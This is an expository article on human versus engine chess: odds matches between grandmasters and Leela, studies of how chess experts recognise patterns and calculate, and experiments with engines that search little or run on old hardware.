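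The match was originally planned for 90 minutes plus 30 seconds. Benjamin said an hour would work just as well, because at knight odds a player mostly needs time to check that he has overlooked nothing. Many moves keep a winning position, so there is little point in searching for the best one.

### Blitz with a rook or queen to spare

Even with an extra knight, the world's best players lose heavily to the engine at blitz. The day after Benjamin's match, Caruana played nine games at 3+2 and lost 8½–½. Nakamura played 16 games in May 2025. He won the first, drew two and lost thirteen, according to Kaufman in a 2025 discussion with Guier, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Players in the world's top 50 had previously scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Another strong grandmaster, David Paravyan, needed well over a hundred games to win one.

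Nakamura planned to play only three games but kept going because he wanted a second win. He talked to his audience throughout and resigned some games early, presumably because he wasn't playing for a draw. Kaufman thought 13–3 would have been a fairer result than 14–2. That score would still put Nakamura about 250 rating points below Leela.

Nakamura then lost 9½–4½ at rook odds, also at 3+2 (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He performed about 210 points better with rook odds than with knight odds, but he had White in eight of the fourteen games, and Lc0 estimates that playing White instead of Black is worth about 100 points in odds chess. Without that help, the improvement would have been nearer 150. Leela's faster hardware in the rook-odds match, however, would have reduced the improvement.

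Before the rook-odds match, Nakamura had also drawn a bullet match at queen odds. That result fits the queen-odds bot's wider record. Between November 2024 and January 2025, playing White at 1+0, the bot had 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. Kaufman estimated its Lichess bullet rating at about 3350, roughly equal to the top human's. Blass pointed out that mouse speed matters a great deal in one-minute games, so part of the gap is unrelated to thinking.

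In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games at queen for knight, where Leela starts without its queen and the human without a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent against strong players in the first 300 games, played at three minutes with no added time, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, eventually won the prize with a total of 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best result at that speed was 25–32, by Felix Xie, an international master (the title below grandmaster).

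Xiong credited his success to his experience of bullet games at full queen odds. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one added second per move gave players over a minute more. Another challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with Leela missing both knights and each side given three minutes for the whole game. The prize goes to the first person to have more wins than losses and at least ten wins. Kaufman expected this to again take a player of Xiong's strength.

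### What blitz costs, in rating points

An event that Blass organised in November 2025 allows a direct estimate. Nineteen players at a Jerusalem club played Leela, mostly at rook odds, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. They sat at real boards and entered their moves on Lichess when ready. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares the results with Leela's blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

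| Games at rook odds | Opponents' average rating | Leela's score | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, 90+30, all players | 2166 | 22 from 31 | 2321 |
| Classical, 90+30, titled players | about 2290 | 11½ from 17 | 2417 |
| Blitz, mostly 3+2 | 2714 | 44½ from 59 | 2909 |

A player would thus need a rating of 2321 to score half the points against Leela in slow games, and 2909 in blitz. Since Leela moves quickly in both, Kaufman attributes the 588-point difference to people playing worse in blitz. He rounds it to 600 and puts the usual estimate at about 500, so he suggests that hurrying harms people's play more in odds games than in normal ones.

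However, the two groups of opponents were very different. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the group was on average 100 points stronger than its ratings, Leela's classical performance rating was 2421 and the gap shrinks to 488.

Early draws point in the same direction. Leela's settings are based on an opponent strong enough to score half the points, so it will repeat moves for a draw if the opening goes badly. Weaker players tend to accept the draw, while stronger ones play on. If Leela had won four of its eight drawn games, its performance rating would have been 2380 and the gap 529.

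The titled players are a better comparison because they were less inclined to settle for an early draw. Against them, the gap is 492 points, almost exactly Kaufman's standard figure. The Jerusalem results therefore give little support to his suggestion that hurrying does more harm in odds games. Assuming the games are independent, chance alone could shift the 588 figure by about 145 points either way and the 492 figure by about 170.

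The other comparisons point to a similar cost, once they take account of how much extra time the players had.

| Comparison | Increase in time per move | Rating gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 3+2 to 10+5 | 3 times | 330 | 208 |
| Benjamin, 10+3 to 60+30 | 7 times | 418 | 150 |
| Jerusalem, all players | 24 times | 588 | 128 |
| Jerusalem, titled players | 24 times | 492 | 107 |

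Liang's row rests on only four slower games, all assumed to have been played at the starting speed of 10+5. The other rows suggest that doubling the thinking time is worth 100 to 150 points against this opponent. Before the Jerusalem event, Kaufman guessed that tripling the time would be worth 200 points, or 126 per doubling. The gain per doubling may well shrink as games get longer, but there is too little data to confirm this.

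The slow and blitz games at Wijk aan Zee also differed by a factor of 24 in thinking time, and grandmasters' average loss per move nearly doubled in blitz. A drop of about 500 points sounds more dramatic, but the two findings are compatible. A player who is a rook ahead can make many small errors and still win, but very few large ones, and the odds bots are built to induce large errors.

### The handicap that makes a game even

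The results imply the following handicaps for someone near the top of the world list.

| Time control | Handicap for roughly even chances | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1+0 | A queen | Kaufman's estimate, and Nakamura's drawn bullet match |
| 3+1 | Slightly less than queen for knight | Xiong's 20–14 |
| 3+2 | More than a rook | Nakamura's 4½–9½ at rook odds |
| 10+5 | A knight | Kaufman's guess for Nakamura |
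| 90+30 | Less than a knight | Kaufman's estimates after Jerusalem |

Kaufman estimates that in classical chess a player needs a rating of about 2600 to break even with Leela at knight odds, 2400 at rook odds and 2000 at two-knight odds. For games with 45 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move, he adds about 100 points to the knight and rook figures. A player rated 2800 should therefore beat Leela at knight odds in classical chess, but no player of that strength has tried it in a match. The evidence for the 2600 estimate is limited, because only two players faced knight odds at Jerusalem, and each lost one game.

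The handicaps in the table range from about three pawns to eight or nine. Lc0's 2024 values were 3 points for the knight, 4.6 for the rook and 9 for the queen, and Kaufman now prefers 3, 4 and 8 for the starting position. The bots have improved from month to month, so the rows do not all describe the same opponent. Lc0's estimates from early 2024, before most of the improvements, put the original knight-odds bot at 2630 on the FIDE scale in rapid chess and 2700 in blitz. At 1+1 it had won 178 games, drawn two and lost none.

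Odds results measure how much of a lead people need against an engine, but they do not supply the human Elo rating that engines lack. Lc0's rule of thumb equates each point of material with 70 rating points, so a knight is worth 210. Leela performed at 2429 against Benjamin, and adding 210 would put it at about 2640 in an even game, which would make Carlsen the clear favourite. The rule may hold for the step from one handicap to the next, but the first missing piece must lower an engine's rating by far more than the rule implies.

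### How a winning position slips away

Against perfect play, Leela would lose every game from these starting positions, so each point it scores depends on human error. One participant in the discussion of Nakamura's matches described the bot as playing the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest. Kaufman partly disagreed, because avoiding even exchanges is sound for the side with less material against any opponent, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than by 5 to 4. In his tests, the odds bots also did far better than normal engines when giving odds to programs that imitate people, and he believed some advantage remained against traditional engines.

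The programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make dumb oversights at that speed, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He wrote that humans lose partly because they blunder and partly because they are outplayed, and that at full queen odds there is usually a fairly obvious blunder.

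The slow games in Jerusalem are evidence against part of Whittington's objection. Kaufman says most of Leela's 18 wins at rook odds came from deep complications, not obvious blunders. Nobody beat Leela with a Lichess accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because Lichess bases its score on changes in winning chances, so a player who stays a rook ahead gets a high score almost automatically.

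Much of the difficulty is avoiding a serious error for the whole game. A player who makes such an error once in every hundred moves has a 49 per cent chance of playing 70 moves without one, and at twice that rate the chance falls to 24 per cent. Steadiness and calculation are hard to separate here, because a player short of time has less opportunity to check each move. Benjamin's remark about needing time to avoid oversights suggests that much of the benefit of a slow game comes from being able to check moves.

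Unfamiliar openings are another handicap for the human. Grandmasters know little theory for positions in which one side lacks a knight, while Leela has an opening book that Kaufman updates based on the bots' results. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024), an account by the grandmaster who commentated on that match, describes how Navara dealt with this. He played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and used the same sound set-ups in every game. He also gave himself five rules, including to exchange queens, keep positions quiet and watch the clock. Even so, when he shortened the time control to 3+1, he lost on time in a game where his extra piece was no longer enough.

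The published reports come mainly from the bots' developers, who also choose which matches to publicise. But most of the games are public on Lichess, and outsiders check them. When Kaufman wrote that an anonymous grandmaster had scored 4½–5½ at 20+5, Blass looked up the games and found that one of the losses was at 3+2. The other nine games were at 15+5, and the grandmaster scored 4½–4½ in them.

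## How a grandmaster finds a move, and what limits the process

Odds matches and blunder counts measure how badly people go wrong, but they don't show the thinking behind the mistakes. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied players' thinking directly in experiments he published in 1946. He showed each player an unfamiliar position, asked for the best move, and recorded what the player said while thinking aloud. His subjects included several of the strongest grandmasters of the day.

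The grandmasters calculated about as far ahead as strong amateurs and considered about as many positions. Players at both levels rarely looked at more than a hundred positions before deciding (Gobet and Charness, 2006, *Expertise in Chess*). But the grandmasters chose better moves and chose them sooner.

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), Gobet repeated the experiment with one of de Groot's positions and 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels.

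| | Masters (2200–2450) | Experts (2000–2200) | Class A (1800–2000) | Class B (1600–1800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions mentioned | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Positions per minute | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Average depth, in plies | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes before calculating | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Masters looked about two plies deeper than class B players and considered half as many first moves as class A players. The differences in speed and in the number of positions were too small to be statistically reliable. Only 15 of the 48 players chose the best move, a winning bishop capture. These numbers come from a single position and include only what players put into words.

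### Seeing the position

A master has an advantage before calculating any moves. In eye-tracking experiments that Gobet and Charness review, experts choosing a move looked at more relevant squares than intermediate players did in their first five glances, which take little more than a second. The experts often looked at an empty square between pieces, apparently taking in several pieces at once.

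De Groot also tested memory by showing players a position for five seconds or less and asking them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly. Chase and Simon ran a similar test for *Perception in Chess* (1973) with a master, a class A player and a beginner. In middlegame positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

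The master therefore didn't have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as a single chunk, much as a reader remembers a word rather than its separate letters. In their account, everyone can hold only about five chunks in short-term memory. Five chunks of four or five pieces each cover most of the board, while a beginner whose chunks are single pieces remembers only about five.

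Chase and Simon had only three subjects, and later experiments corrected some details. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that strong players remember random positions slightly better than weak ones. A player who knows more patterns will find a few of them even in a random arrangement. Chunks are also larger than Chase and Simon thought. Their master had to pick up real pieces, so the number he could hold at once limited the apparent size of his chunks. When Gobet and Simon used a computer display, masters and grandmasters had chunks of up to 17 pieces on average.

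A more serious problem was that the original theory made memorizing too slow. It assumed that storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, so a player who sees a position for five seconds should have to hold it in short-term memory, where a distracting task should disrupt it. But such a task barely affects recall. In Gobet and Simon's *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), players saw up to five positions for five seconds each, and the experts remembered more pieces than the theory allowed.

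Gobet and Simon therefore added templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core and open slots. A player who has studied the Caro-Kann Defence, for instance, may have a template for a typical position after 20 moves, with slots for the pieces whose squares vary. The template also links the position to suitable plans, an evaluation and the endgames that tend to follow. Filling a slot takes only about a quarter of a second.

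Estimates of how many chunks a player needs come from computer models of memory. The estimate from an early program was between 10,000 and 100,000 for a master. CHREST, a later program that learns chunks and templates from master games, needed at least 300,000 to reach a grandmaster's level of recall. These figures show how many chunks a particular program needs to remember positions as well as a person does. Nobody has counted the chunks in a player's memory.

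The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the early estimate was far too high, because one chunk could represent the same group of pieces anywhere on the board. But positions became harder to remember when experimenters swapped quarters of the board or mirrored the position, so players apparently store patterns together with their location.

### From candidate moves to a choice

A position has about 30 legal moves, and the Swiss masters considered only three of them on average. According to chunking theory, a familiar pattern brings to mind the moves that usually go with it, and the player never thinks of most of the others. The player imagines one of these moves on the board, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and thinks of the opponent's reply in the same way. Recognition and calculation alternate, so experiments can't easily separate them.

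*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) describes SEARCH, Gobet's computer model of this process. The model doesn't play chess itself, but assigns a time to each mental step to predict how deeply and how fast a player with a given number of chunks will calculate. Imagining a move takes two seconds. Evaluating the final position is quick if the player recognises it and takes ten seconds otherwise. A line ends when the player reaches an evaluation, when no further move comes to mind, or when the imagined board becomes too blurred.

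A five-ply line, the average depth for the Swiss masters, would take ten seconds to imagine and up to ten more to evaluate. At that rate, a player would get through at least 15 positions a minute, three times the number the masters mentioned. The masters also spent some of their time getting to know the position and returning to earlier lines, and they presumably saw things they didn't mention.

De Groot noticed that players went over the same moves repeatedly, usually looking a little further ahead each time, and called this progressive deepening. He thought it made up for the limits of memory and let players use what they had found in one line when examining another. Gobet found that stronger players tended to examine the same first move several times in a row, while weaker ones more often switched to a different move and came back later.

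A player can stop calculating a line once he can evaluate the position it leads to. The deepest line in the Swiss experiment, 23 plies, came from a class A player, although someone with enough knowledge could judge the position after no more than nine. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't evaluate the positions along the way until he reached a very simple endgame. A master would have recognised the outcome earlier and spent the time on something else.

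### Whether better players look further ahead

Holding argued that chunking theory overstated the role of recognition. In his own theory, SEEK, he attributed skill to search, evaluation and general knowledge. He pointed out that de Groot had compared only five grandmasters with five strong amateurs, too few players to reveal a moderate difference in how deeply the two groups searched.

An experiment also supported his view. In 1982, Holding and Reynolds showed players partly random positions, which contain few familiar patterns. The stronger players remembered no more of these positions after eight seconds than the weaker players did, but they chose better moves after a few minutes' thought. If recognition were the main source of skill, their advantage should have largely disappeared.

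Gobet and Simon (1998) replied in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that familiar patterns can appear during calculation even if the starting position has few of them, so a memory test at the start misses them. Schultetus and Charness later repeated the experiment and tested memory again after the players had chosen their moves. By then, the stronger players did remember the positions better. They may have found new patterns while thinking, as Schultetus and Charness suggest, but a player who has calculated well will probably remember the position better anyway. The result therefore doesn't show whether recognizing patterns led to good calculation or followed from it.

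Gobet and Simon, who were defending their own theory, accepted Holding's criticisms of chunk size and storage speed but rejected the rest. They also denied having claimed that search was unimportant. Both sides agreed that knowledge guides search. They differed mainly about how much knowledge and search each contribute, and neither side had a theory precise enough to quantify this.

The evidence on whether stronger players search deeper is mixed. Among players below master level, Charness found that average depth increased by about half a ply for every 200 rating points, and the Swiss results give about 0.6. At higher ratings, the trend can reverse. When Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to solve tactical problems, masters rated about 2200 examined 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves, while international masters and grandmasters examined 23 to an average depth of 3.6.

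Gobet explains the reversal with two effects of templates. Knowing which moves go with a pattern lets a player search faster and deeper, while knowing how to evaluate the pattern makes deep search less necessary. He assumes that players learn the evaluations later, so their search first gets deeper and then shallower. This is plausible, but it is hard to use measurements of depth to refute a theory that can account for both changes.

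The difficulty of the positions may matter more. De Groot's position doesn't require very deep calculation, so a grandmaster has no reason to look further. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, used complex positions and found large differences between skill levels in depth, speed and the number of positions examined. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. So the limit of about a hundred positions comes from fairly easy problems, and players can exceed it on harder ones.

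In a game simpler than chess, researchers can use players' moves to estimate how far ahead they plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had people play four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board and fitted a computer model to each person's choices. The model evaluates positions by counting features, such as pieces lined up together, and explores the most promising lines first. At every move it also ignores some features at random, to represent lapses of attention.

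Thirty people played five sessions and gained about 90 rating points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' judgement of which features matter did not improve, and lowered their ratings by about seven points. In data from 1,000 users of a mobile app, over 100 games each, players also planned more deeply and overlooked fewer features with experience, but their judgement also improved.

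Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that players of this game searched deeper as they improved. The increase in depth is more reliable than the absolute estimate of four to six moves, because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled and plans the later moves only loosely. The game has few features to learn, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess, where many are far from obvious. They also found that better players were better at rebuilding the features the model uses to evaluate positions. Quicker recognition may allow deeper planning.

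### Positions per minute

The Swiss masters mentioned 4.8 positions per minute. Stockfish examines 600,000 per second on a notebook computer, which is about 7.5 million times the masters' rate. If a strong master facing a difficult position manages ten times the Swiss rate, Stockfish is still about 750,000 times as fast.

The comparison overstates the practical gap, because an engine spends most of its time on moves a master would never consider. People get more out of each position they examine, since otherwise they couldn't compete with any program. But selectivity helps only when the ignored moves are bad ones. A master who considers three candidates and misses the fourth will not find it by calculating the first three more deeply, whereas an engine can check almost every move at least briefly.

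### The fading board

A player who calculates must remember a position that isn't on the board. Computers store each position exactly, but in SEARCH, a model of how human players think ahead, the imagined position fades at a constant rate and eventually becomes too vague to use. Campitelli and Gobet (2005), in *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*, add that other imagined positions and what the player is looking at interfere with it.

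Saariluoma's experiments with dictated games show how much knowledge helps players keep a position in mind. He read out one move every two seconds to players who couldn't see a board. After 15 moves, masters remembered the position almost perfectly if the moves came from a real game or were random but legal. They did badly when the random moves could break the rules. Legal random moves lead away from familiar positions only slowly, but as those games went on, the masters' memory of them declined much faster than their memory of real games.

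Players find it harder to choose good moves while doing a second task that occupies visual and spatial memory, but a purely verbal task has little effect. The Monaco grandmasters probably coped well blindfold because the current position changes by only one move at a time, so they could store it in long-term memory. By contrast, a player who is calculating must build and discard one position after another.

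Template theory's timings suggest why some of these positions are much harder to keep in mind. A player can record a change in a quarter of a second if the imagined position fits a known template, but otherwise needs eight seconds to store a new chunk, four times as long as it takes to imagine the next move. Players should therefore lose track sooner in unfamiliar positions, which may be part of the difficulty in odds games.

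### When a familiar move blocks a better one

Knowledge can also mislead people when a familiar solution stops them from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Saariluoma tested for something similar with positions that allowed two ways to force checkmate, one familiar and the other shorter but unusual. Masters usually chose the familiar one.

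The preference did no harm in these positions, because both moves win, but it is harmful when the familiar move throws away an advantage or only the unusual one works. The experiment doesn't show whether masters failed to see the shorter mate or stopped looking once they had found a win, which is sensible when time is short. Either way, the habit comes from the recognition that makes their search efficient. More time may not fix it, because a player satisfied with a move has little reason to keep thinking.

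### Lapses and fatigue

People also overlook things they know. In the four-in-a-row study, these lapses mattered at least as much as planning. In a separate experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Players planned deeper with more time, by about 0.6 of a move from 5 to 20 seconds, but they did not play better. According to the model, they overlooked more features with 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning.

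The researchers inferred these lapses from a setting in the model rather than observing them directly. The players were not experts, and grandmasters do benefit from more time. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that lack of time causes every oversight.

The study did not measure fatigue, which is hard to isolate in chess because players also have less time on the clock and face different kinds of positions later in a game. A program does not tire, since its hardware runs as fast on move 70 as on move 1.

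### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) propose a much more general limit in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that human behaviour of all kinds proceeds at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains this rate as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second. For example, a fast typist might make ten keystrokes a second, but each carries only about one bit because the preceding letters make it fairly predictable.

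The estimate is an average across activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. Zheng and Meister contrast it with the roughly one billion bits per second that they estimate enter the senses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* derives this figure from the eye's 6 million cones, light-sensitive cells that each transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Meister told The New York Times (2024) that the result was a counterweight to the hyperbole about how powerful the brain is.

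Other researchers dispute the number. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 35 bits per second for speech and 52 for cognition, and Zheng and Meister themselves put reading at 28 to 45. Even these figures would leave an enormous gap between input and behaviour. Another objection is that all the measurements involve a particular task and a natural body. Typing speed, for example, depends on the fingers and the keyboard as well as the brain.

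A general limit on thought may well slow a chess player's calculation, but the figure of 10 bits per second does not measure that limit. Choosing one of 30 equally likely moves conveys log2 30, or 4.9 bits, so a grandmaster who takes two minutes per move produces about 0.04 bits per second, far below the supposed limit. Stockfish produces the same amount at the same pace, because the measure captures how much a choice communicates and ignores the work of choosing well. Even a player who calculates ahead by picking one of four plausible moves every two seconds produces only one bit per second.

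### What training changes

Training mainly adds knowledge, and players show no sign of running out of room for it. Storing 300,000 chunks at eight seconds each, with no forgetting or repetition, would take 667 hours. Real learning is much slower, but serious players spend far more than 667 hours on the game.

Knowledge makes a player's search more selective, which can improve results without making the search deeper. Charness followed one Canadian player for nine years. The player's rating rose from about 1600 to 2300, a very large gain, but his depth of search did not increase significantly. One player can't settle the matter, and if the test positions were easy, he had less reason to look deeper.

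Practice lets a chess player fit more of a position into each chunk, but it seems to have little effect on how many chunks short-term memory can hold or on memory for anything else. Children who play chess remember chess positions better than adults who don't play, yet the same adults remember more digits.

Calculation speed is harder to classify. Campitelli and Gobet found that stronger players searched considerably faster in complex positions, so practice probably helps. Familiar sequences of moves may also come to mind as a unit. But nothing in these studies suggests that people learn to follow many lines at once. Lapses also become less common with experience. In four-in-a-row, the chance of overlooking a feature fell by about 1.2 percentage points per session, but it was still well above zero after five sessions.

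## Chess engines with little search or old hardware

Researchers and hobbyists have limited how much chess engines can search, to find out whether the engines beat people by speed or by judgement. Some stop a program from looking ahead at all, and others run it so slowly that it can examine only a few thousand positions per move.

### A network that doesn't look ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a network to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search without searching (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, holds 15.3 billion move values for about 530 million positions. Computing them one after another would have taken about 24 years.

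They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict these values. Each value is a percentage chance of winning, and the researchers divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins. For a given position and move, the network assigns a probability to each bin. Its estimate of the winning chance is the average of the bins, weighted by those probabilities. If it gave half its probability to a bin near 60 per cent and half to a bin near 70, the estimate would be about 65. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without working out the opponent's replies.

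Memorised positions explain little of the network's strength. Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 puzzles also appeared in the training data, yet the largest network, with 270 million weights, solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The same network reached a rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games against people on Lichess.

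### What the rating of 2895 means

That number is higher than Carlsen's record classical rating, but it comes from Lichess's pool of players, not FIDE's. The human opponents were also short of time. The network needs about 57 milliseconds per move on a specialised chip, so blitz doesn't weaken its play, whereas the grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee lost nearly twice as much per move in blitz as in slow games. The rating therefore shows that the network can compete with strong players in blitz, but the same players might well beat it if each side had two hours.

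The network's Lichess rating against other programs was 2299, 596 points lower than its rating against humans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People resign lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. People and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely. Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, reached 2713 against bots. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 8 per cent against it, so the network learned much, but far from all, of what Stockfish's search finds.

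The program also used some search when it was winning easily. Because many winning moves fall into the top bin, the network could not distinguish a quick checkmate from a slow one and sometimes failed to make progress towards mate. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent, the program used Stockfish to choose among them. This can't explain how the network reached winning positions, but without it some wins would probably have become draws.

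In *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, an online discussion, one commenter thought DeepMind had surely got further without search than anyone else, but wanted it to admit plainly if its network fell slightly short of grandmaster level. Another replied that the claim about DeepMind's lead was quite possibly wrong, because the Leela team already claimed that its newest networks' first-choice moves were of grandmaster strength.

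### Leela's networks without search

Without search, a Leela network can either play the move it ranks first, which takes a single evaluation, or evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the best move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measured both methods on a scale that fixes DeepMind's largest network at 2299.

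| Network | Playing its first choice | Evaluating every legal move |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's largest, 2024 | – | 2299 |
| Leela, older convolutional design | 2096 | 2168 |
| Leela transformer, 2024 | 2347 | 2385 |
| Leela transformer, 2026 | 2374 | 2466 |

The 2026 network is 75 points stronger than DeepMind's even when it just plays its first choice, using about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Much of the improvement comes from a design that treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and learns how pieces connect them. If its 167-point lead in the last column carried over to games against people, its Lichess blitz rating would be about 3060, but Monroe and colleagues didn't test this.

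Small differences in the table mean little, because the ratings depend on which programs took part. Ruoss and colleagues measured a different convolutional Leela network at 2418, 250 points above the one in the table. However, the Leela developers' tests of their networks' first choices without search agree with the table. Matovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes their estimate that an earlier transformer was nearly 300 points stronger than their best convolutional network. Lc0 (2024) also found that this transformer's first choices solved more hard puzzles than DeepMind's network did by evaluating every move.

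In a few positions, a network that doesn't search can judge better than an engine that searches billions of positions. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position against Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still put itself seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than a hundred moves. Without any search, a Leela network gave the only saving move a probability of 93 per cent and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Fortresses are hard for engines that rely on search because nothing changes as far ahead as they can search. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it doesn't show how often such positions occur.

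### Andrew Tang's bullet games

In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang, a specialist in very fast chess, played 44 games against an early version of Leela running on a consumer graphics card. Lichess's *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* gives the results.

| Games | Time control | Tang's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15+2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5+2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1+0 | 1½ |
| 30 | Tang's choice, mostly 15 seconds per player | 2½ |

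Tang's score of 4 out of 44 puts him exactly 400 rating points below Leela. All his points came from the fastest games, although a shorter clock usually favours the machine. His only win shows one possible reason. Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move that captured a piece with its queen but lost the queen to a simple bishop check. The network gave the capture a 90 per cent chance of being the right move and the bishop check only a 10 per cent chance of being the right reply. Leela's search concentrates on moves the network rates highly, so in such a short time it hardly examined the check. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the mistake.

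The scores at different speeds come from too few games to prove that lack of time hurt Leela more than Tang. In three of his six draws, Tang set up a fortress and kept moving until the rules ended the game, and Leela could not offer or accept a draw. But Leela's loss of its queen was clearly a blunder that a little calculation would have prevented. Leela had just beaten a grandmaster six times in a row when it made this mistake, which resembles a human oversight.

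### Modern engines on slow computers

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match with Kasparov. Coding Horror's *Chess* points out that Kasparov won the first game without anything like that speed, so strong play can't require it. Later programs have also played strongly without searching that fast.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) measured how slow a computer would have to be for Stockfish 8 to play at Kasparov's level. He ran about 10,000 matches of Stockfish against slowed-down copies of itself and older engines, limiting how many positions it could examine in each game. He used old speed tests to work out which computers could have examined that many in tournament time. Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, his figure for Kasparov, at a speed equivalent to 68 million instructions per second. A desktop computer with a 486 processor could run 70 million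 in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Hippke simulated the slow machines by limiting search but kept a modern amount of memory, so a real 486 would have done somewhat worse. He estimated that his speed figures were off by no more than 50 per cent, which is small compared with the thousandfold differences he was measuring.

A hobbyist who posts as EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a tiny computer with a processor like that of a cheap phone from about 2010. *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (Chess Engines Diary, 2025) reprints his account. Stockfish searched only 2,200 positions a second, but it easily beat Fritz Bahrain, the program that drew a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. He then slowed the processor further and gave Stockfish 17.1 a thirtieth of its opponent's time. In the main test, the opponent was Stockfish 1.0 on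 a much faster computer. He rated this opponent at 2850 because it had performed about 50 points better than Fritz.

| Time for Stockfish 17.1 | Positions per move | Score in 100 games | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+2 | About 8,000 | 36 | 2750 |
| 6+4 | About 16,000 | 59½ | 2900 |

Carlsen's rating of 2804 corresponds to a search of about 10,000 positions per move. Stockfish 17 examines that many in a sixtieth of a second on the notebook computer mentioned earlier, so it would need about one second for a whole game. The developers estimated seven seconds for version 11 on a four-core computer, which is the same order of magnitude.

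These ratings could easily be wrong by 100 points. Chance alone could shift each 100-game result by about 60 points, and the scale is based on one drawn match with Kramnik. Since doubling the speed added about 150 points here, an error of 100 points would change the required speed by a factor of about 1.6. An ordinary computer is thousands of times faster than necessary, so that error hardly matters.

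The slowed Stockfish searched so little that its weaknesses looked rather human. When short of time, it often blundered into tactics two to four moves long, and it failed to win many good positions. Its positional play was still far better than Stockfish 1.0's.

### Old software on fast computers

The opposite experiment is to run an old program on a modern computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a test in which Rebel 6, an engine rated 2415 on a 1990s computer, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish 13. Faster hardware clearly did not make up for decades-old software, though the size of the gap can't be measured when one side loses every game.

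A very large advantage in thinking time can make up for a smaller age gap between engines. Kovaci ran a 2026 tournament, described in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, in which the older engine Houdini 6 scored 202½ out of 400 against newer ones. Houdini presumably had the hundredfold time advantage, because it would have lost heavily on equal terms. Stockfish 17 still beat it 12½–7½.

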